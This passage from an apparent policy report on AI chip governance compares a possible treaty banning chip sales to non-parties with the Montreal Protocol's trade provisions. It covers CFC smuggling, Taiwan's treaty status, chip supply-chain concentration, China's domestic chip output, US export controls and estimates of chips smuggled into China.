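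Russia, China and India were all parties when smugglers sold their CFCs in Europe and the United States. The few states still outside the treaty made hardly any CFCs, so they could have supplied little of the 20,000 tonnes. The foam makers' CFC-11 seems to have come largely from factories inside China. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties has not begun, so we cannot yet judge from smuggling whether it works.

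EIA's *Illegal trade in refrigerants* traces this trade to the treaty's separate deadlines, which cut supply in rich countries while production in developing ones was still growing. India and China might not have joined without the later deadlines. If they had stayed out, Article 4 would have made their exports to parties illegal, but the treaty would not have limited their production. From 1996, rich countries had to stop consuming new CFCs whatever their source, so a ban on trade with non-parties would hardly have changed what customs officers had to look for.

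The smuggling does not show that Article 4 was a poor way to persuade states to join. A garage could refill an old car's air conditioner with smuggled refrigerant, but a company that exported refrigerators needed a reliable supply and foreign customers who could legally import its products. The black market probably did little to reduce the pressure on South Korea or Thailand to join.

This illegal trade casts doubt on how well parties could have enforced the ban against a large producer outside the treaty. Customs officers who missed thousands of tonnes of CFCs from Russia and China would have had the same difficulty detecting CFCs from a non-party. The parties never had to enforce the ban against such a producer because nearly every producer had joined.

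There is also little evidence about smuggling in the other direction, from parties to non-parties. American, European and Indian officials looked for illegal CFCs because their own governments had limited them. Non-parties had no such limits, so their officials had no reason to seize or report a shipment. The quantities must have been small, because so few people lived in these countries by 1997. But a ban on selling AI chips to countries outside an agreement would depend on stopping this kind of trade, and the importing government would usually want the chips to arrive.

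## Who makes AI chips, and the position of Taiwan

A ban on selling AI chips to non-parties can work only if the places that make the chips apply it. The parties to the Montreal Protocol were well placed to apply their ban because their own factories made nearly all of the ozone-depleting chemicals. TSMC, a company in Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so it could not join a treaty in the ordinary way. China could join one, but it has begun to make its own AI chips.

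### The steps from design to server

| Step | What happens | Main companies | How concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits | NVIDIA (United States) | NVIDIA designs the vast majority of AI chips |
| Lithography machines | The machines print circuits with light; the finest lines need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light | ASML (Netherlands) | ASML is the only maker of EUV machines |
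| Fabrication | A factory prints the processors on silicon wafers and cuts them into "dies" | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90 per cent of the most advanced processors |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Stacked memory chips feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Two or three companies dominate |
| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory on one base | TSMC | Mostly in Taiwan |
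| Server assembly | Workers mount the chips on boards and build them into servers | Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies | Plants in several countries; the easiest step to move |

The shares for the first four steps come from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, which includes a draft treaty. According to its notes, most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's "five-nanometre" process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Smaller numbers in these names indicate newer generations of technology. ASML's machines contain German mirrors and American light sources, and Japanese companies supply other machines and chemicals that TSMC needs.

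An AI chip is easy to tell from a phone chip made in the same factory because it has far more high-bandwidth memory and has special circuits for multiplying large tables of numbers. Inspectors could therefore count AI chips without controlling everything else the factory makes.

### Which states would have to join

A non-party with no chip industry needs every one of these steps, so any one of several states could cut off its supply. But the ban works only if nobody else supplies what the members withhold, and some states could weaken it more than others by staying out.

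If the Netherlands stayed out of the agreement, ASML could sell EUV machines to any country, although the buyer would need years to build a factory around them. If South Korea stayed out, its companies could sell high-bandwidth memory to China, which makes its own processors but has too little memory for them. If the United States stayed out, American companies could sell finished chips anywhere, because they own the designs and place the orders with TSMC.

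Taiwan is the most difficult case. TSMC already owns its EUV machines and could keep selling chips to outsiders for some time. The members could stop it by withholding American designs, Korean memory and Dutch spare parts, but they would lose most of their own chip supply. So the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and probably Japan would all have to apply the ban.

China would have to join for a different reason. It has companies at nearly every step of chip production, though they trail the leaders, so outside an agreement it could keep making chips for itself and sell some to other outsiders. For now it has few to spare. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei, China's largest maker of AI chips, has admitted that supply cannot keep up with demand.

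### How many AI chips China makes

Estimates of China's AI chip output differ widely, mainly because they count different things. Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI processors in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*, but that total includes both fast chips and much slower ones. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, consider only chips comparable with NVIDIA's H200, a slightly newer relative of the H100. They cite an estimate that just under a million H200s would be more than twice China's expected output in 2026, which implies fewer than 500,000 such chips.

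Huawei's own targets fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the company's reported goal for 2025 as 400,000 Ascend 910 chips. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* reports that Huawei planned 750,000 of the newer Ascend 950PR for 2026. The 950PR performs between NVIDIA's H100 and H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*.

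Huawei is much further behind when measured by computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. The shortage of high-bandwidth memory is its main constraint, even after Epoch allows for stockpiled and smuggled memory and slower substitutes. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* adds that China has very limited access to advanced fabrication and packaging, and that the gap between its demand and supply is widening.

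Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure from deliberately generous assumptions:

| Year | Huawei chips assumed | Share of NVIDIA's total computing power |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 800,000 | 5% |
| 2026 | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 4 million | 2% |

Huawei's share halves in 2027 although its output doubles. That requires NVIDIA's total to grow roughly fourfold in a year, or more if Huawei's chips also get faster, as Huawei expects. Huawei plans to launch two versions of its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). Peddie notes that the version for training models will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule.

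Huawei and its Chinese rivals could supply nearly all of China's AI chip market while the country remained short of computing power, because their share rises when NVIDIA sells less there. The United States has limited NVIDIA's exports to China, and Beijing has reportedly made some companies buy domestic chips as a condition of importing foreign ones. TrendForce expected Chinese suppliers to win about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect the share to reach 90 per cent, and Morgan Stanley forecasts 86 per cent by 2030.

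Being short of computing power would not keep China below a compute cap, though. Huawei's CloudMatrix system links 384 of its Ascend processors and performs roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, at nearly four times the power draw of comparable NVIDIA equipment. Suppose it sustains half that speed in training. One system would then reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the lowest of the caps in current proposals, in less than eighty days:

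10²⁴ ÷ (1.5 × 10¹⁷ per second) ≈ 6.7 million seconds ≈ 77 days

Reaching the highest cap, 10²⁷ FLOP, in a hundred days would take about 770 systems, or almost 300,000 processors. That is less than a fifth of what Chinese companies delivered in 2025, though many of those were slower. China could therefore exceed any of the proposed caps with chips from its own companies, if it were willing to pay for the electricity. Keeping China under a cap would require its agreement, although a sales ban might stop it from leading.

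### How long an outsider would need to catch up

CFCs were much easier to make than AI chips. According to the OECD, a Belgian producer first made them in 1892, and General Motors found in 1929 that they worked well as coolants. South Korea went from importing most of its CFCs to making most of them itself within eight years. A refrigerator ran equally well on Korean or American CFC-12, so a ban on selling CFCs to a country could do less harm if the country had longer to prepare.

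Each generation of advanced chips has cost more to develop than the one before, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel still compete to make the most advanced processors. Tom's Hardware puts Chinese AI chips for data centres five to ten years behind those of NVIDIA and its American rival AMD. The Council on Foreign Relations says that SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, cannot advance beyond the seven-nanometre level because it cannot buy the necessary machines. TSMC began mass production at that level in 2018, so the gap in fabrication is about eight years.

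China would not necessarily catch up in eight years, because TSMC and NVIDIA keep improving their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as NVIDIA.

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about China's factories in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. It estimates that SMIC could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Its baseline forecast assumes that no more than 20,000 a month go to Huawei. SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it gave Huawei all of its advanced capacity. Huawei is also building its own factories, some of them outside the reach of export controls.

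The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because SemiAnalysis is counting processor dies, and a die is not much use for AI without fast memory. The low forecasts should hold if memory stays scarce, but if Chinese companies learn to make enough of it, millions more dies could become working chips within a year or two, and forecasts of 2 or 4 per cent would look far too low. The memory supply is therefore a better guide to China's independence than how many years its factories are behind TSMC.

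Tang and Tran warn that even conditions on permitted sales push China to make its own chips. Controls can therefore shorten the dependence on foreign chips that makes them effective. Tang and Tran also doubt that allowing sales would slow China's effort to make its own chips, since Beijing seems to treat imports as a stopgap.

Other countries would probably need longer than China to build an AI chip industry. China set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and twelve years later, with a huge home market and many trained engineers, its companies still depend on foreign memory. A smaller country would also have to get chipmaking machines from abroad. Article 4 only required parties to discourage exports of technology for making CFCs, but an agreement on chips would work only if parties stopped selling these machines to outsiders. If they did, few outsiders apart from China could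 hope to make AI chips in quantity within a decade.

### Taiwan and the words "State not party"

Only states and regional organisations of states can join the Montreal Protocol. The United Nations secretary-general keeps the treaty's membership records, and the UN has recognised Beijing as the only government of China since 1971, so Taiwan could not join. Article 4, as published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, bans trade with "any State not party to this Protocol", which raised the question of whether the ban covered Taiwan.

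The question mattered to Britain because Hong Kong, then a British territory, traded in CFCs with Taiwan, and British companies owned production plants there. British officials argued about it in letters and minutes now in the National Archives.

The UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office described the disagreement over whether the bans applied to Taiwan in February 1993. It favoured the American State Department's reading, under which Taiwan was not a State and the bans did not apply to it. Britain had already advised Hong Kong that it could keep trading with Taiwan. But the European Commission regarded Taiwan as a non-party, because the European regulation implementing Article 4 said "non-Parties" and omitted the word "State". An official wrote in the Department of the Environment's *Montreal Protocol* (1993) that the trouble this omission caused was little understood.

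At the treaty meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992, British diplomats explored two ways of applying the Protocol to Taiwan without recognising it as a state. The parties could take a formal decision under their general power to do whatever the treaty's purposes required, or reach an understanding about Article 4 outside the meeting. After Taiwan raised the matter in a public statement, the British saw no further chance of getting China to agree.

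The parties could legally have gone ahead without China because they needed only a two-thirds majority, as Hogwood explained in *Montreal Protocol* (1993). Hogwood, who worked on environmental affairs at the Foreign Office, thought they were unlikely to do so. The environment department called China's membership "the jewel in the crown", and the parties did not want to risk China's withdrawal.

In *Montreal Protocol* (1993), Jill Barrett, a Foreign Office lawyer, considered the American reading legitimate but "rather literal", and not fully in keeping with the treaty's environmental aims. However, the alternative, counting Taiwan as a non-party, might create an "unliftable ban". Taiwan might make all the required cuts and still be unable to trade, because the parties would not agree to exempt it as they exempted other non-parties that complied.

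The Foreign Office chose the literal reading and accepted that this had a drawback. Hogwood wrote that Britain could tell Taiwan it expected compliance but would find this difficult to enforce.

The Department of Trade and Industry had another form of pressure in mind. In its *Montreal Protocol* (1993), an official named Ian Fletcher looked ahead to Taiwan's membership of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization. GATT members may not normally discriminate against one another, but Article XX allows measures needed to protect human, animal or plant life or health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily "between countries where the same conditions prevail".

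Fletcher thought the damage from ozone loss clearly met the first test. On the second, he argued that a government's policy on CFCs was itself one of the "conditions". If Taiwan's policy fell short of the Protocol, GATT members could therefore restrict trade with it just as they did with other non-parties. The Protocol would neither require nor authorise these restrictions, so members would be acting on their own authority. Fletcher even thought they would have to restrict trade with Taiwan, since punishing other GATT members for the same policy while sparing Taiwan would be discriminatory.

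Britain largely got the wording it wanted. In June 1993, Jill Barrett found that four of the five trade articles in a new draft European regulation used "any State not party". The fifth, on states outside the treaty that complied with it, still used "non-Party", and Barrett recommended changing it too.

### Taiwan's own controls

Taiwan adopted the treaty's limits on its own. Its government set up a working group in 1989, issued rules in 1993, and cut consumption of halons to zero from 1994 and of CFCs from 1996, according to *Environmental Policies and Countermeasures for Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODS)* (2024). These were the deadlines for developed countries, while developing countries had ten more years. Taiwan later followed the developed countries' timetable for HCFCs too.

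Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), of Taiwan's environment ministry, write in their report on the 2024 treaty meetings that Taiwan follows the rules partly to avoid trade sanctions and keep its industries competitive, though they also mention its environmental responsibilities. This is direct evidence of motive, but it dates from three decades after the decisions about CFCs.

Evidence from the time is mixed on whether the trade bans drove Taiwan to phase out CFCs. Taiwan had a large electronics industry that sold to the United States and Europe, and set up its working group before the first bans began. It also cared enough about its position to raise it publicly in Copenhagen. But it finished the phase-out after the US and British governments had decided that Article 4 did not cover it. If the ban had been its only reason, it could have slowed down.

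Taiwan may have feared separate measures of the kind Fletcher described, or a ban by the European Community. Its companies may also have had little reason to resist, since the OECD found that new ways of cleaning electronics often cost less than using CFCs. *Policy and Entrepreneurial Responses to the Montreal Protocol*, a study of six Asian economies that included Taiwan, found that quantity limits were very effective in reducing CFC consumption, but this finding concerns how governments made the cuts, not why they wanted them. Fear for exports probably played a part, but nothing in this record shows that it was decisive.

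Taiwan has copied Article 4. Under rules that took effect in 2025, it allows trade in HFCs only with "countries or regions" that comply with the Protocol, according to ChemRadar's *Taiwan, China to Fully Regulate 18 Hydrofluorocarbons Starting 2025*. In 2020, it also notified the World Trade Organization of its ban on importing ozone-depleting chemicals. The WTO (2020) record lists the justification as Article XX(b), the exception that Fletcher had relied on.

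But an outsider that complies voluntarily can choose its own terms. Taiwan plans to cut HFC consumption by 80 per cent by 2045, which matches the timetable for most developing countries rather than the faster one for developed countries.

Taiwan still has no seat at the treaty's meetings. Its officials attend as representatives of the Industrial Technology Research Institute, a Taiwanese body accredited as a non-governmental organisation. A delegate's registration form for the 2014 meeting, reproduced in an official Taiwanese travel report, lists the

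 delegate's country as "OBSERVER". TSMC began in 1987 as an offshoot of the same institute.

### What the ozone solution offers a chip treaty

If a chip treaty restricted trade only with "any State not party", governments could again argue that it did not apply to Taiwan. TSMC could keep supplying members, but companies could also ship unlimited finished chips to Taiwan, and the treaty would not oblige Taiwan to refuse sales to outsiders. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It avoids this gap by barring sales to "non-Party States or other entities". But read strictly, that wording would stop ASML from selling machines to TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Adding an import ban like the one in Article 4 would stop members from buying most of the world's advanced processors.

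The ozone case suggests a way to address both problems. Taiwan could put the treaty's rules into its own law, including the ban on selling to non-parties, and the parties could trade with it as if it were one of them. If Taiwan stopped complying, they could restrict trade with it through measures outside the treaty, as Fletcher proposed. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory, which does not have to be a state, so the trade rules that Fletcher expected to apply now do.

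The legal argument would be harder to make for chips because governments disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, whereas Fletcher could take the harm from ozone loss as established. The threat of a trade ban would also be less believable. Other countries could manage without Taiwan's CFCs, but ending trade with TSMC would hurt them at least as much as Taiwan.

The United States can already influence where TSMC's output goes, because American companies design most of the chips. Tang and Tran describe a rule under which H200s for China must travel from Taiwan through an American testing laboratory, so that the United States can collect a 25 per cent tariff. The United States could therefore use its own law to enforce much of a sales ban in Taiwan, even if Taiwan joined no agreement. Other members would have to trust the United States to apply the ban fairly, including to its own allies.

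Members of a chip agreement would also want to check what TSMC makes and where its chips go. Members of the ozone treaty mostly report their own figures, but a chip agreement would probably need inspectors inside the plants. Beijing might object to any arrangement that seemed to treat Taiwan as a state. Nuclear inspections provide a partial precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency.

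In 1993 the parties would not risk losing China, which mattered to them largely because of the CFCs it might use in future. A chip treaty would need China from the start, because China can already build systems large enough to break the proposed caps. The treaty would need TSMC's cooperation just as much, so its negotiators would have to find wording on Taiwan that Beijing could tolerate. Because the British attempt in Copenhagen collapsed once the issue became public, they would be wise to settle the wording privately before anyone signs.

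## United States limits on chip exports, and chip smuggling

No group of states has yet agreed to withhold AI chips from non-members, but the United States has barred sales of its best chips to China since 2022 and required licences for sales to many other countries. These export controls are the closest existing practice to a trade ban on chips. They also show how many chips get through when the buyers' government does not object.

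### From October 2022 to the diffusion rule

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, began requiring a licence to sell advanced AI chips to anyone in China. It generally presumed that it would refuse applications, so the requirement amounted to a ban. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, calls this a reversal of nearly thirty years of trade policy.

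The rule defined an advanced chip by its arithmetic speed and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. NVIDIA responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced but exchanged data more slowly. Chinese customers bought nearly 240,000 of them in about a year, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security closed this gap with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic speed. It sold about 1.5 million of them to China before the Bureau required a licence for that chip too, in April 2025.

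Beyond China, the 2023 controls also covered countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on. From November 2023, they covered companies anywhere in the world that had a Chinese parent company. The Bureau restated this requirement in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

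The Biden administration published the global AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule's three groups of countries.

| Group | Which countries | What they could buy |
|---|---|---|
| Close allies | A short list, without Israel, Poland or Switzerland | Almost anything |
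| Middle group | Most of the world | About 50,000 H100s per country from 2025 to 2027, or twice that after an agreement with Washington |
| Arms-embargoed countries | China, Russia, Iran and others | Nothing, as before |

The rule set the quota at 790 million units of "total processing performance", which Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) converts to roughly 50,000 H100s. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, so an H100 scores about 15,800.

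A company in the middle group could buy about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. A data centre operator could exceed a country's quota with the Bureau's approval, which required strict security and extensive reporting. Approved American operators had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. The big cloud companies could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power in middle-group countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one of them.

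These quotas would not have worked as the kind of compute cap that AI treaty drafts propose. If each H100 sustains 10¹⁵ operations a second, a country with its full quota of 50,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest cap in current proposals, in about 230 days, and 10²⁵ FLOP in less than three days. The rule's designers set the limits to keep the largest clusters in the United States and a few allied countries.

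India, Israel and other governments complained about their place in the middle group, and American companies objected too. In May 2025, days before exporters had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so the quotas were never applied to any country.

### H200 sales and the rules in force in December 2026

In January 2026 the administration went further and opened a legal route for H200s to China. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the Bureau began judging each application on its merits instead of presuming refusal. The rule, published in the Federal Register, limits shipments of a chip to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. Sellers must also certify that American customers will not go short, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

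These conditions protect American supply and aim to exclude military users, but they do not limit the models that a Chinese company may train. Tang and Tran doubt that American officials can check whether the conditions are being met once the chips are in China. Deliveries were slow to start, partly because Beijing was rationing imports. ChinaTalk left the pending H200 orders out of its count because regulators had not cleared them.

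The latest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. Companies with headquarters or a parent in the United States are exempt in all five countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

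Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists the other main changes:

- The rule restores the earlier licence requirements for China, the Gulf states, Central Asia and other countries that the Bureau considers risky.
- It requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that will rent more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power to companies with Chinese parents. Until then the Bureau had not treated such rentals as exports.
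- It gives chip factories such as TSMC's fewer ways to show that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is not a restricted AI chip.
- It formally removes most of the diffusion rule from the regulations.

Countries on none of these lists, including many whose chip imports the diffusion rule would have rationed, can again buy chips without a licence, unless the buyer's parent company is in China or another embargoed country.

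### What Washington asks of host states

The United States mainly asks host states to keep the chips and related technology away from China. The diffusion rule would have offered governments in the middle group more chips if they adopted American technology standards and protections. Biden administration officials spent months helping to arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, but did not reach a broader agreement with the Emirati government. Carnegie urged the next administration to require the Gulf states to stop investing in China's AI and chip industries as a condition of access to chips.

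The United States wants Southeast Asian governments to police chip smuggling. The November rule warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. The department may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements or a lower status under the export rules, and it may blacklist the companies involved. If the import restrictions covered ordinary goods, Malaysia or Thailand might fear them more than the loss of chips, much as South Korea had more to lose in electronics exports than in CFCs.

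The exemption for American companies also affects what a host state gets. An American cloud company needs no licence to fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips, while a Malaysian company has to apply for one. The host gets investment and perhaps local computing services, but the American company decides who uses the chips.

### How the controls differ from Article 4

In 1992, a state that wanted to keep buying CFCs could ratify the Protocol, or comply with its limits and ask the parties for an exemption. Neither the diffusion rule nor the rules that replaced it gave countries such definite options. The diffusion rule did not specify how a country could move from the middle group to the close allies. Carnegie criticised this omission, but would still have kept the exact requirements vague to preserve American bargaining power. A treaty has to state its terms precisely, because a government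 cannot judge whether to join until it knows them.

The United States also does not limit its own computing power. Parties to the Montreal Protocol were giving up the same chemicals they withheld from non-parties, so they could present the ban as a shared sacrifice. American controls restrict other countries' computing power while American companies build as much as they can. Brazil cannot gain unrestricted access to chips by capping its own AI training, because the controls are not meant to enforce a cap.

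The controls have no tipping point either. If the United States adds Poland to its list of close allies, Brazil loses nothing, so the pressure on Brazil does not grow as the list gets longer.

American policy has also changed quickly. The United States published a worldwide quota system in January 2025 and abandoned it in May, then relaxed a near-ban on H200s for China in January 2026. A government that gave up Chinese investment to obtain chips would rely on both the current administration and the next to keep the bargain. The parties to the Protocol could change their rules too, but only through decisions and amendments that many governments had to accept.

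One American rule comes closer to Article 4. In December 2024 the Bureau extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking machines from South Korea, with a possible exemption if the country adopted equivalent controls. A country could thus escape the restriction by imposing it on others, and the Protocol set the same condition for exempting a non-party.

### Whether allies could apply the same controls

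The United States could apply its export limits to South Korean memory chips because of its foreign direct product rule. The rule applies American law to goods made abroad with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from them. CSIS writes that the December 2024 version effectively treats every chip in the world as American in origin. None of the allies CSIS examined has a comparable power.

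Most can, however, require licences for particular goods. The Netherlands did this for chipmaking machines in 2023, under a European regulation that lets member states act on public security grounds. Japan did it for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. Both measures were narrower than the American ones. Neither government restricted what its citizens could do to help Chinese chip factories, and neither blacklisted Chinese chip companies.

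| Power | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| License a type of chip or machine | Yes | Yes |
| Apply the control to all of China | Yes | No, except partly in Taiwan |
| Blacklist companies for reasons beyond weapons | Yes | Very limited; the EU has to use sanctions law |
| Cover goods made in other countries | Yes | No |

An export control can fail if the government imposing it has no power over production abroad. When Japan tightened controls on exports of certain chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese companies legally moved production to their Korean subsidiaries. The drafters of the Montreal Protocol feared the same kind of leakage from CFC plants.

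The existing multilateral route would be too slow for chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement, under which governments coordinate controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, needs the consent of every member, including Russia, and adding an item can take three years. Its founding document also says that it will not target any state, so it could hardly apply a ban that names non-parties.

Slow coordination has already given Chinese buyers time to stock up. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their controls in March 2023, but Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment in June and July rose to $5 billion, from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A chip agreement would encourage the same rush if its sales ban started long after governments announced it. The Protocol's drafters could give several years' notice because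 hoarded CFCs would eventually run out, unlike hoarded chips, which would keep working.

CSIS concludes that willingness and enforcement capacity matter as much as legal authority, since the Netherlands and Japan acted under laws they already had. A treaty would help with legal authority and willingness, because members would have to pass matching legislation and could see others doing the same. But China has threatened governments that follow the American controls, and since 2020 it has passed at least five laws that let it retaliate in kind. Allies therefore risk the kind of retaliation that raises the tipping point in Barrett and Dannenberg's model.

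### Chips as leverage

Carnegie makes the better case for using chips as a bargaining tool. Many governments want large data centres and cannot yet get comparable chips in quantity from other suppliers, so they have reason to offer something in return. Carnegie proposes combining country groups with negotiated agreements and treating reliable partners such as India more generously.

But it also describes serious difficulties. The American government would have to negotiate dozens of agreements and process thousands of licences with a small staff. It might give away valuable technology for minor trade concessions, or ask too much and push customers towards Chinese suppliers. A treaty with common terms that any country could accept would avoid much of the work that separate deals require.

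Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are becoming less useful as a point of control because developers keep finding ways to do more with less hardware. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled American ones at far lower cost. But according to CSIS, DeepSeek reportedly trained its May 2024 model on A100s stockpiled before the 2022 controls, and its R1 model on H800s, which were legal until October 2023. The controls could not have denied it those chips, so its success shows the value of a stockpile at least as much as the value of efficient software.

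Chatham House's other objection, that Washington changes its policy too often, weakens the case for leverage more. Allies cannot plan around rules that may not last, and some are investing in their own AI infrastructure to depend less on American suppliers. These investments make a threat to cut off chips less effective.

### Estimates of chip smuggling

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed later estimate, puts the total by the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing speed of one H100, so a newer B200 counts as about two and a half.

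Epoch approached the number from two directions. It first listed alleged cases of diversion from indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never arrived, then scaled it up for smuggling that nobody had detected:

total smuggled = chips in known cases that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected

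If the known cases account for 150,000 H100-equivalents that reached China, and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, the total is 600,000. At a detection rate of 80 per cent, the total is under 190,000, and at 10 per cent it is 1.5 million. Most of the uncertainty in the total comes from having to guess this rate. Epoch's middle value is 25 per cent, which it bases partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud.

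Epoch's other method started from the black market inside China. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell restricted chips. Epoch multiplied a range for the number of dealers by a range for their yearly sales, then added an allowance for buyers who don't use dealers. This gave a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the known cases. Epoch then combined the two estimates by averaging thousands of random draws from both. The combined median of 660,000 is above the midpoint of the two medians because each estimate has a long tail of very high values.

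The published estimates share some data and methods, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents uses a 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch borrowed parts of the CNAS method for its count of dealers. A single new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 alone from 240,000 to 312,000 after American prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

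### The main cases of 2025 and 2026

American prosecutors have charged several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, with diverting servers containing $2.5 billion worth of NVIDIA chips to a front company that passed them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025, and alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered went there. A court has yet to test most of these allegations.

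| Case | Chips | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 unaccounted for | $1.7 billion |
| Aperia | About 10,000 | $250 million |
| Li Ming | About 5,600 | $140 million |
| Hao Global | 1,776 | Not public in Epoch's list |

The Hao Global case led to a plea deal, but the Megaspeed case is unresolved. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA processors between 2023 and November 2025, but NVIDIA's records of Megaspeed's sites account for about 86,000. The rest may be in China or elsewhere, and Epoch allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation and that NVIDIA stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce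 Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), updated two weeks later, says that the Justice Department has not confirmed an investigation and that no charges are public.

The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's list of diversion cases. If undetected smuggling follows the same pattern, closing a few large channels would reduce it sharply. But large schemes are easier to detect, so the list may be missing many small ones.

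### Smuggled chips as a share of China's computing power

ChinaTalk estimates that China has legally imported about 460,000 H100-equivalents and made about 904,000 itself. With Epoch's median for smuggling, the share of smuggled chips among all those in the country is:

660,000 ÷ (460,000 + 904,000 + 660,000) ≈ 33 per cent

Chinese companies also rent perhaps a million H100-equivalents in other countries, so the share is lower if we count all the computing power they can use rather than only the chips in China.

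| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Share of chips inside China | Share including rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 (Epoch's low figure) | 18% | 11% |
| 452,000 (ChinaTalk) | 25% | 16% |
| 660,000 (Epoch's median) | 33% | 22% |
| 1.6 million (Epoch's high figure) | 54% | 40% |

Even the low figure is a serious leak for an agreement with a compute cap. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a hundred days takes nearly 120,000 H100s, less than half of 290,000. A developer could not easily assemble that many smuggled chips into one working cluster, because they arrive in separate lots and go to many buyers, and NVIDIA does not service them. But reaching 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time takes only about 120 H100s. One Chinese dealer told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, which would be enough if they were H100s.

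The smuggled total of 660,000 H100-equivalents looks small from the supplier's side, at about 3 per cent of the world's stock. American controls have clearly left China with less computing power than it would otherwise have bought, but they have not come close to keeping it below any of the proposed caps. Smuggling is only part of the reason, as China's own factories have supplied more computing power than smugglers have.

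### Enforcement and location checks

Smuggling grew despite the controls. Epoch's median estimates of smuggled compute rise from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because newer chips are faster and partly because the ban on H20s led Chinese buyers to use the black market. Epoch thinks the recent prosecutions may have reduced smuggling, but nobody has yet published a comparable estimate for 2026.

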